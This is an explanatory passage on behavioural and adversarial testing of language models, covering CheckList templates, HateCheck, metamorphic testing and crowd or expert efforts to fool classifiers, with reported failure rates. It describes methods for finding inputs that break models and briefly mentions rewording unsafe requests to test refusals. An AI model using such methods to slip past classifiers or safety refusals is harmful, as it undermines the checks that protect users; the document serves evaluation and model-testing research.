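The software fills the template with every combination of entries from the lists, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". The expected label for all of them is negative. With 5 negations, 10 verbs and 10 nouns, the template would give 500 sentences.

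The tester can lengthen a list by having a language model suggest words for a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa's suggestions included "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then has to sort the suggestions, because "regret" would reverse the expected label.

Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the cases in this test. The released sentiment tests seem to contain 500 cases each, judging by a file name in the code repository, *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). If so, the calculation is

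failure rate = failures ÷ cases = 382 ÷ 500 = 76.4%.

The 95% Wilson interval for 382 out of 500 is about 72% to 80%, but this precision is misleading because the cases are so similar. Suppose a model always understands "didn't" and never understands "can't say I". Its failure rate is 50% if these are the only two negations on the list, but 10% if the list also has eight others that it understands. So the tester should also calculate the failure rate for each word or phrase used to fill a blank.

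The other two types of test need a rule for how much change counts. Ribeiro and colleagues count an invariance test as failed only if the model's answer changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1. Otherwise a tiny shift could make a nearly undecided model fail. A directional test counts as failed only if the sentiment score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1.

### What the tests found in 2019

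In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives their failure rates on four negation tests.

| Example and expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (positive or neutral) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
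| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (positive or neutral) | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." (negative) | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

On the film-review benchmark, BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%. Many of those sentences probably contain other words that reveal the reviewer's opinion, so a model can get them right without handling the negation. The templates remove most of those clues.

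The contrast is much clearer for BERT than for RoBERTa. The film reviews had only two labels, positive and negative, so neither model had learned to answer "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as neutral, but training on two labels does little to encourage such probabilities. Without the test about private aircraft, RoBERTa's failure rates range from 2.6% to 30.2%. These rates are still high for simple sentences, though RoBERTa did better than all three commercial services.

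The commercial services also made mistakes when the edit seemed trivial. Google's answer changed in 20.8% of cases when the testers swapped the place named in a tweet for another. Its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases when they added a negative sentence such as "You are lame."

Templates also let testers change one word and keep the rest of the text fixed. One question-answering test used passages of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked "Who is a doctor?" A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man and woman were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. Replacing "doctor" with "secretary" reversed the pattern, with the model wrongly choosing the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The grammar was the same throughout, so the model must have relied on an association between gender and occupation.

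These models are several generations old, so their failure rates are of historical interest, but anyone can run the same tests on a newer model.

### Two studies of people using CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried the method with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and had fixed many faults that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team devised roughly 30 tests covering all the skills. About half were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about evenly between the other two types. The team had time to implement about 20 of the tests with the researchers' help.

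The researchers had not thought of some of the tests, such as those for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and for implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team found many faults it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version. However, the paper doesn't report how many faults the team found. There was also no comparison session, and five hours of concentrated testing by any method might have uncovered some of the same faults.

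The other study had a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some experience in language processing two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that predicts whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Six worked without further help, six received short descriptions of the skills, and six received both the descriptions and the template software. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person.

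| | No help | Skill descriptions | Descriptions and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated the severity of their own findings from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use), with 3 meaning that the bug was worth investigating and fixing. Self-rating could have favoured the people who had put effort into learning a new method, but someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and reached nearly the same totals.

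Most of the benefit seems to come from the list of skills. It raised the average number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5, whereas the templates added only 0.7, which could easily be chance with six people per group. The people without help mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typing errors. None of them tested negation or the order of events, although the model had serious problems with both. Templates may matter more in a longer study, since people had only two hours and spent part of that time learning the software.

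### Validating a test suite

A wrong label does more damage in a behavioural test than in an ordinary dataset, because a template can copy it into hundreds of cases. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) show how to guard against this in *HateCheck*, a suite of tests for models that detect hate speech. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

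Röttger and colleagues began with a list of 59 functions, meaning kinds of text that a model should classify correctly. These came from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The researchers cut the list to 29 functions, keeping only those they could test with single English texts and clear labels. For example, they left out jokes, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

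Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. "I love immigrants" is a harmless counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually.

Ten trained annotators then labelled the cases, five to each case. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.93. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and every other case from the same templates, 173 in all, which left 3,728. Removing only the 22 would have left some protected groups with fewer cases than others and made the comparison between groups less fair.

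They ran the suite on two commercial services and two BERT models, which they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The table shows accuracy.

| | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Google Jigsaw's Perspective | Two Hat's SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
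| Posts that quote hate in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

The two BERT models and Perspective all misclassified most of the posts that condemn hate, as the interviewees had suspected. The first BERT model got 39.5% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs right, but breaking this result down by slur showed that it got 0% right for three of the five slurs and 89.5% and 100% for the other two.

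A later suite, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Translating the English cases would not have been enough. For instance, most of the languages have no direct equivalent for reclaimed slurs, so the suite leaves them out.

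### How much a pass proves

SiftNinja correctly labelled 96.2% of negated hateful statements as harmless, but it also labelled 91% of the hateful cases as harmless. Its high score on negation is therefore not evidence that it understands negation, since it called nearly everything harmless, and a tester can see this only by including hateful cases. Each test should be paired with one in which similar words require the opposite answer.

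Even a perfect score on a good pair of tests leaves some uncertainty. If a model fails none of n cases drawn independently from some kind of input, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that kind of input is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6%, so the result is consistent with up to 6,000 failures in a million such inputs. The limit also applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. The commercial sentiment services all treated "I am a black woman" and similar sentences as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the services aren't unfair enough to fail a very simple test, not that they are fair. For the same reason, Röttger and colleagues recommend using HateCheck alongside held-out data rather than instead of it.

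Passing a test is weaker evidence of a skill once developers start training models on the tests. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple neural network on MultiNLI examples to which they had added "and false is not true". Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on ordinary examples. When they replaced the added words with "green is not red", its accuracy was 49.0%, because it had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

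*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes using behavioural tests to decide whether a company may release a new version of its product. Developers would write tests that the current version fails, improve the system until it passes, and turn every failure found in use into a permanent test. To reduce overfitting, Liang recommends changing the held-out tests regularly and sampling real use. The plan is sensible, but Liang has not yet compared it with other ways of working.

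### Skills that nobody thinks of testing

A list of general skills helped the 18 study participants, but it doesn't cover everything. The Microsoft team thought of testing hashtags because it knew its customers' texts, and Röttger and colleagues learned about posts that quote hate speech to condemn it from people who deal with moderation systems. Ideas for tests can also come from reading through a model's errors or trying to fool it live.

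There is also no direct way to measure how complete a suite is. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) argues that people can only compare one suite with another, and that which suite is better may depend on the criterion. One suite may uncover more bugs while another contains more varied cases.

Testing one skill at a time can miss failures that occur only when one input combines several difficulties, a limitation that *AutoTestForge* (2025) mentions. A model might handle slang and misspellings separately but not a misspelled slang word. HateCheck deliberately tests slurs and profanity in separate cases, which makes the cause of a failure clearer but leaves out posts that contain both.

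Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impractical. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight features that can each take five values. This makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each.

They use a search algorithm instead. For an in-car assistant, the features of a request include the venue type, food type, minimum rating, politeness and kind of misspelling. The algorithm starts with random combinations of features, and a language model turns each into a request, such as one for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. After scoring the assistant's replies, the algorithm mixes and alters the combinations that led to the worst replies and repeats the process.

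Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests on 18 combinations of systems and models. In nearly all of them, the search found more failures than random testing or systematically combining features. A version that also rewarded variety found fewer failures but more types of failure, which is probably more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. People still have to choose the features, so the search can discover unexpected combinations of them but can't discover a feature missing from the list.

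### Artificial sentences and disputed labels

Few customers would write "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." If a model fails only on sentences that nobody writes, the failure may not matter much. If people find the sentences confusing too, the failure may not indicate a flaw in the model.

Testers can check the second possibility by giving the same sentences to people. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for HANS, a challenge set built to test whether NLI models use three related shortcuts. The most general is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the wrong answer for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcuts give the right label for half of the templates and the wrong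 label for the rest.

Some HANS sentences are odd, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran." Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, so HANS is harder for people too, although three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers scored about the same on both labels, with 75% where the hypothesis was entailed and 77% where it was not. The four models were almost always right in the entailed cases but mostly less than 10% right in the others, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike general difficulty, the shortcuts would produce this one-sided pattern.

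Invariance and directional tests partly avoid the problem, since they can start from real texts. In HateCheck, annotators could also mark cases as unrealistic, and only 23 of the 3,901 cases were marked, each by one person. Still, the cases average only about nine words, so the suite may not detect problems that longer posts cause.

People can disagree about a label even when the sentence is natural. CheckList labels "I didn't love the food" as negative, so a model that answers "neutral" fails, although some people would consider that a fair reading. For "The food is not poor", Ribeiro and colleagues accept either positive or neutral, which is a good way to handle such cases. HateCheck leaves out disputed categories, which makes its scores more trustworthy, but the suite then can't test how a model treats jokes, which moderators also have to deal with.

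If some doubtful labels remain, a tester can estimate how much they matter. For their antonym test, Naik and colleagues used software to replace a word with its opposite and labelled every pair a contradiction, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". In a sample of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators agreed with this label for 86%, so a perfect model might appear to fail about 14% of the test. The six models failed between 64% and 94% of it, so wrong labels explain only a small part of the result.

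### Finding the cause of a failure

A developer can't tell from a high failure rate whether the training data lacked suitable examples or the model is unable to learn the skill. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for NLI, describes a method from 2019 for distinguishing the two. The developer trains the model further on part of the test data and tests it on the rest. If the model now passes, missing examples were probably the cause.

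McCoy and colleagues tried something similar. They had found 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut. They added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, so their earlier failures were due to the training data. The exception was a model that failed because its design ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor".

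But a model may pass the tests because it has memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some templates from training. BERT did well on some of the withheld sentence types, such as those beginning with "certainly" or "probably", but scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. Its training data still contained many passives that don't, so it may have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. A developer who fixes a failure by adding training examples should therefore keep at least one template for the same skill out of the training data.

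Comparing models can also help explain their failures. HateCheck tested two BERT models that had the same design but were trained on different datasets. The model trained on the first dataset correctly classified 34.9% of the template cases about women and 71.0% of those about disabled people, while the other model correctly classified 52.3% and 37.1%. The weak spots must therefore come largely from the training data.

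### Testing without right answers

CheckList's invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing, which three software researchers, Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for an input x₁, only how the output should change when x₁ becomes x₂. A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation:

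if x₁ and x₂ are related in a given way, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related in a given way.

For a program that squares numbers, the relation could be that x and −x give the same result. For a language model, it could be that a question and its paraphrase get the same answer.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a test in which the passage stated that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. GPT-4o was told to use only the passage to answer what geological features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but after the software added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because the passage doesn't state that glaciers form cirques. Someone could argue for "cirque", since glaciers do carve out cirques, but the test works whichever answer is correct, because extra spaces should not change it.

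*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is the largest study of this approach on language models. It collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on question answering, NLI, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (identifying how two people or things in a text are related). In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relation being tested 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, with the highest for swapping two entities in relation extraction, which should reverse the answer, for example from "parent" to "child".

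These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the best current models probably fail less often. False alarms depend less on the model. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the apparent failures and judged only 62% to be real. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. One edit meant to introduce a misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which even a person might not understand. Other false alarms came from comparing answers. The software sometimes failed to recognise that two answers both meant "unknown". In relation extraction, a model could describe Charles II as Charles I's "son" in one answer and his "successor" in the other, and both are right. NLI caused no false alarms in the comparison step because it has only three possible answers. Testers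 can therefore reduce false alarms by asking for answers from a fixed list.

Because answers can vary from run to run, Cho and colleagues repeated about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times. The model failed at least six times in 62% of them and every time in 28%. Repeating a test shows whether a failure is stable, but it doesn't identify false alarms, because a bad edit can cause the same failure in every run. Among the failures people had checked, 21% of the real ones and 23% of the false ones occurred in all ten runs.

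A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. All four datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether GPT-4's answer to the original input matched the label.

| GPT-4 | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 64% | 21% |
| Relation broken | 10% | 5% |

GPT-4's original answer was wrong in 26% of the tests. The relation still held in about four fifths of these, usually because the model made a similar mistake both times. In another 10% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation was broken, and ordinary testing on the labelled data would have missed any real failures among them. Someone who already has labels should therefore use them and add metamorphic tests to look for further problems.

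*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce false alarms by using an NLI model to reject edits that change a text's meaning. People judged 94.7% of the accepted edits to be valid, but the filter also rejects some valid edits. It can't prevent false alarms caused by a faulty comparison of answers. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording unsafe requests affects whether models refuse them. People confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures the software reported. A failure rate may therefore be far too high if nobody has checked the failures by hand.

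According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers now also use metamorphic tests to look for invented facts and to test chatbots over several turns of conversation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, advises companies to start with five to ten relations specific to their product and to run them whenever the model or its instructions change. Some false alarms are tolerable here, because the same bad edits recur in each run and a developer can watch for a rise in the failure rate. Fixing the failures is harder. A failed test of ordinary software often leads to a particular line of code, but a language model's failure may come from its training, which the company using it usually can't change.

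## Collecting examples from people who try to fool the model

In adversarial data collection, many people look for weaknesses at once, and each of them sees within moments whether an idea has worked.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method to collect about 169,000 NLI examples from crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Each of their three rounds had the same steps:

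1. Give a worker a passage and a target label. The instructions describe entailment as "definitely correct", contradiction as "definitely incorrect" and neutral as neither.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
3. Run the model at once and show the worker how probable it considers each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again, with a limit of 5 tries in the first round and 10 in the others.
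5. If the model chose a different label, the worker explains why it might have made the mistake.
6. Two other people check the label. If only one of them agrees with the writer, a third decides.
7. After collecting enough examples, train a new model on them and start the next round with new passages.

When the checkers agreed on a different label, Nie and colleagues adopted that label and used the pair only for training. They discarded pairs on which nobody agreed. Hypotheses that the model classified correctly went into the training data unchecked, while the development and test sets contain only validated model errors.

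### One example from writing to checking

In round 2, a worker received a passage about melee weapons and the target label "contradiction". According to the passage, people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, whereas ranged weapons act at a distance. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment", and the worker explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand but not ranged combat. One checker chose "contradiction", another chose "neutral", and a third settled the label by choosing "contradiction".

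The person who chose neutral had a point, because the passage doesn't rule out throwing a melee weapon. But the model's answer is wrong either way, so the dispute affects only the dataset label.

Another label has become outdated. The passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. Both checkers agreed in 2019 that this was an entailment, but it stopped being true a year later. A model marked wrong on this pair today may be calculating the ages correctly from the current date.

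### What changed over three rounds

The first round used a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa and added a fact-checking dataset and the first round's examples to the training data. The third round's models were also trained on the second round's examples. Passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third added news, fiction, instructions, and transcripts of trials and debates.

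The validated error rate is

validated errors ÷ all examples collected.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 19,000 | 47,000 | 103,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Validated errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per validated error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

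The drop from 18.33% to 8.07% may not be due only to a better model. Nie and colleagues point out that the error rate measures the model only if the writers and passages stay equally good. Workers will find fewer errors in the same model if they are tired and stop trying new ideas, or if their passages give them little to write about. Passages that are harder for the model raise the rate. This probably explains the small rise in round 3, since the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell again, to 6.92%.

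The number of tries is also hard to interpret. The mean would have risen in round 2 even against the same model, because workers were allowed 10 tries instead of 5. The median, which doubled from 2 to 4, is better evidence because both values are below the old limit.

Dividing the mean time by the mean number of tries gives about 59 seconds per try in round 1, 55 in round 2 and 44 in round 3. Workers may have become faster with practice or taken less care. To separate these explanations from an improvement in the model, researchers could have the same workers try to fool the old and new models in random order, using similar passages, without telling them which model they faced.

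Checking mattered more as the models improved. The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only 49% in each later round. Real errors became much rarer, while the share of examples with an unconfirmed error fell only from 11.4% to 8.5%. Without the checks, the round 2 model would have appeared to fail twice as often as it did.

### What fooled the models

Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 validated errors from each round with the kinds of reasoning they required. An error could have several tags. Reasoning about numbers, often dates and ages, appeared in 38% of the errors in round 1, 32% in round 2 and 10% in round 3. The share that needed outside knowledge or additional facts rose from 53% to 63%.

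The models may have become better with numbers, but the passages changed too. About 72% of the development passages in the first two rounds contained numbers, compared with 42% in round 3, so the later writers had fewer numbers to work with. The tags also cover only errors, so they don't show how often the model failed on each kind of reasoning.

The writers' explanations are another source of ideas about why the model fails. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model labeled it neutral instead of entailed. The writer suspected that the word "believed" caused the error. This one error doesn't show whether the writer was right, but it would be easy to replace "believed they knew" with "knew" and run the model again.

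### How pay affects the errors people find

People paid to fool a model look for whatever earns them money. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost ran into this problem in 2011 with *Beat the Machine*, an early version of the method. They wanted to test classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech or adult content, and were most interested in "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model is confident and wrong.

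Random sampling is a slow way to find such cases. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier errs on 5% of pages of each kind. The share of pages with hate speech that it misses is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one page in 20,000. A reviewer who read that many pages would also come across about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier had flagged.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Mechanical Turk to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. They had to change the game several times:

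- At first, players waited minutes or hours for a human judge to decide whether they had succeeded, so they couldn't learn from their attempts. The researchers then showed them the classifier's answer immediately and awarded provisional points, which became permanent once a judge had confirmed the error.
- Players then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, and could then reject irrelevant pages at once.
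- A fixed bonus gave players no reason to look for serious errors. In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, to a maximum of 50 cents.

With this version, 27% of the pages submitted to the hate speech task revealed an error, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content the figures were 25% and 16%. This comparison is biased towards the game, because players could try a page and submit it only if it looked promising, whereas reviewers had to judge every page in their sample. The severity of the errors is stronger evidence for the game, since the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that players found, while most errors in the sample were near misses.

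Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the players had found patterns or just isolated errors. They trained a new classifier to separate the missed offensive pages from the harmless ones that the old classifier had flagged, and the new classifier did well on pages it had not seen. This suggests that the errors had something in common. However, a player who found one kind of page that fooled the old classifier would have had good reason to submit more like it, so some of the pattern may come from the players.

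*Adversarial NLI* paid workers a bonus only for model errors that the checkers confirmed, so writing a hypothesis with the wrong label earned them nothing extra. Nie and colleagues also raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the game with software that uses simple rules to approximate the model's confident predictions. Workers try to find cases that contradict a rule. The rules give them a place to start, but they may overlook errors that the rules don't describe.

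### Experts who edit one sentence at a time

Experts are fewer than crowdworkers, but they may know better where to look and what to change. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, a competition in which research teams built systems or tried to break them. The main task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

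The breakers, who were trying to fool the systems, first saw how the systems had classified 500 sentences. They then chose sentences from a second set and changed each one slightly to make a minimal pair. In the organisers' example, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still positive but contains a word that often signals anger. A pair broke a system only if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. If the change is small enough, it points to the cause of the error.

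A breaking team's score was the average, over all N systems, of

(system's accuracy on ordinary sentences) × (share of the team's pairs that broke it).

Suppose there are two systems. One has an accuracy of 80% and breaks on 40% of a team's pairs, and the other has an accuracy of 60% and breaks on half of them. The team scores

(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.31,

or 31 out of 100. Multiplying by accuracy gives teams more credit for breaking a good system.

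At least in 2017, linguistic knowledge worked better than automatic rewriting. Teams from Utrecht University and Ohio State University used a range of linguistic tricks and scored 31.17 and 28.66. The University of Melbourne used software to choose and replace words, with some human supervision, and scored 19.28. A company in Vilnius had neural networks rewrite sentences, picked 100 of the results by hand and scored 7.48.

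Under the rule about pairs, a system that gets both sentences wrong doesn't count as breaking on that pair. The system with the lowest average F1 of the six (0.457) broke on 26.0% of the pairs, about as often as the system with the highest (0.528), which broke on 25.4%. The break rate is therefore useful for locating weaknesses but not for comparing systems.

One Ohio State pair broke all six systems. The original review calls a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that is "a little too willing" to indulge itself. The team changed this to "just willing enough" and labelled the edited version positive. Every system classified both versions as negative. Some people would too, since the edited review still contains "bizarre" and "repulsive". Ettinger and colleagues considered some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check disputed ones in future. They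 also found that some teams had changed sentences too much for the pairs to be minimal.

Few people took part. One researcher and one university team submitted three systems between them for the sentiment task, and the organisers added three more. In a second task, systems had to find the words in a sentence that answer a question about its verb. Nobody outside the organising group built a system for it, and only one team tried to break the organisers' own. Ettinger and colleagues blamed the low turnout on the short timetable. They also suspected that researchers might not want others to break their work in public, so they suggested anonymous entries.

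Editing an existing sentence can help non-experts too. For the sentiment task on the Dynabench platform, Kiela and colleagues asked some workers to write a sentence from scratch and others to edit a sentence from a real review. The editors usually made substantial changes. Their sentences were also more varied in language than the other group's, probably because many people come up with the same few ideas when they start from scratch.

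### Stronger models in the loop

The errors people find also depend on the model they are trying to fool. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured this by repeating the same collection process with three question-answering models. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The worker won if the F1 between this answer and the model's was 40% or lower. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80%, so the model wins. But if the worker highlights one word and the model gives a five-word answer containing it, F1 is 33%, so the worker wins even though the model included the right word.

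Each task asked for up to five questions that fooled the model. A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right on SQuAD | 65.5% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Workers' success rate | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per task | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Answerable questions | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
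| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

RoBERTa made 62% fewer errors than BiDAF on SQuAD, but the workers' attempts to fool it succeeded only 26% less often. The comparison is rough because the two measures define an error differently. Still, the SQuAD scores seem to overstate how much harder RoBERTa was to fool.

The questions also became harder for people, whose F1 fell by almost five points between the BiDAF and RoBERTa collections. Some of the models' errors therefore came from questions that were difficult for anyone. Questions collected against a stronger model need more careful checking, because a confusing question may be one of the few things that still fool it.

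Workers used fewer of the passage's words when they were trying to fool a model. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 with BiDAF in the loop and 2.0 with RoBERTa. Workers may have avoided the passage's words only because the task page told them to, not because they had discovered that the models relied on matching words.

Bartolo and colleagues put some effort into selecting workers. Newcomers had to complete a training exercise, which the researchers reviewed. After that, the number of tasks they reviewed for a worker who had completed n tasks was

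5 × log₁₀(n) + 1, rounded down,

which is 6 for someone with 10 tasks and 11 for someone with 100. If fewer than 80% were acceptable, the worker lost access and the researchers discarded all of that person's work.

### Errors specific to one model or one writer

A model's error may depend on chance details of its training. To check this, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and tested the new copies on development questions that the original had got wrong. On average, the new copies of BiDAF answered 10.7% of these questions exactly right, those of RoBERTa 15.7% and those of BERT 19.7%. At least four fifths of the errors therefore recurred, which makes them reasonable candidates for failure modes, though the rest were probably not worth explaining.

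Using several models during collection reduces the risk of gathering examples that fool only one of them. In the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, each attempt went to a RoBERTa model picked at random from a group trained with different random seeds. RoBERTa models trained on the same data scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the resulting test sets, where guessing gives 33%. Workers had therefore found weaknesses that the models shared.

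These weaknesses may still be specific to RoBERTa. BERT, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the round 1 examples, scored 32.6% on the round 2 test set. Nie and colleagues took results like this as a sign that the two designs have different weaknesses. But 32.6% is no better than guessing, so BERT didn't handle these examples well either, though it wasn't consistently wrong about them. For a fourth round on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different designs.

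Writers have habits, and a model trained on their examples may learn them. To check for this, Nie and colleagues used some workers' examples only in the test set. Before training on any of the new examples, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on the part written by those workers. After training on all three rounds, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. BERT's scores rose from 19.8% and 19.9% to 49.3% and 44.2%.

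Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. It is small compared with the improvement, but it appeared only after training, as one would expect if the models had learned some of the regular writers' habits. Reserving writers takes little effort, and nobody could have measured this effect without doing so.

### Dynabench's first four tasks

Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a platform for collecting such examples in a web browser, in September 2020, according to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020). Visitors could try to fool a model or check other people's examples, and could see which words had most influenced the model's answer. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a news item about the platform, quotes a sentence that the platform's sentiment model wrongly labeled positive: "People who say this pizza is delicious are wonderfully deluded."

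| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The hate speech task had the highest rate. Kiela and colleagues hired analysts for it, trained them and gave them regular feedback, because online hate takes many forms and often depends on context. In the last three rounds, the analysts also made small changes to about half of the texts to flip the correct label. Their training may have helped them find errors, but hate speech may also be harder for models. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the rates across tasks, since the models and interfaces differed.

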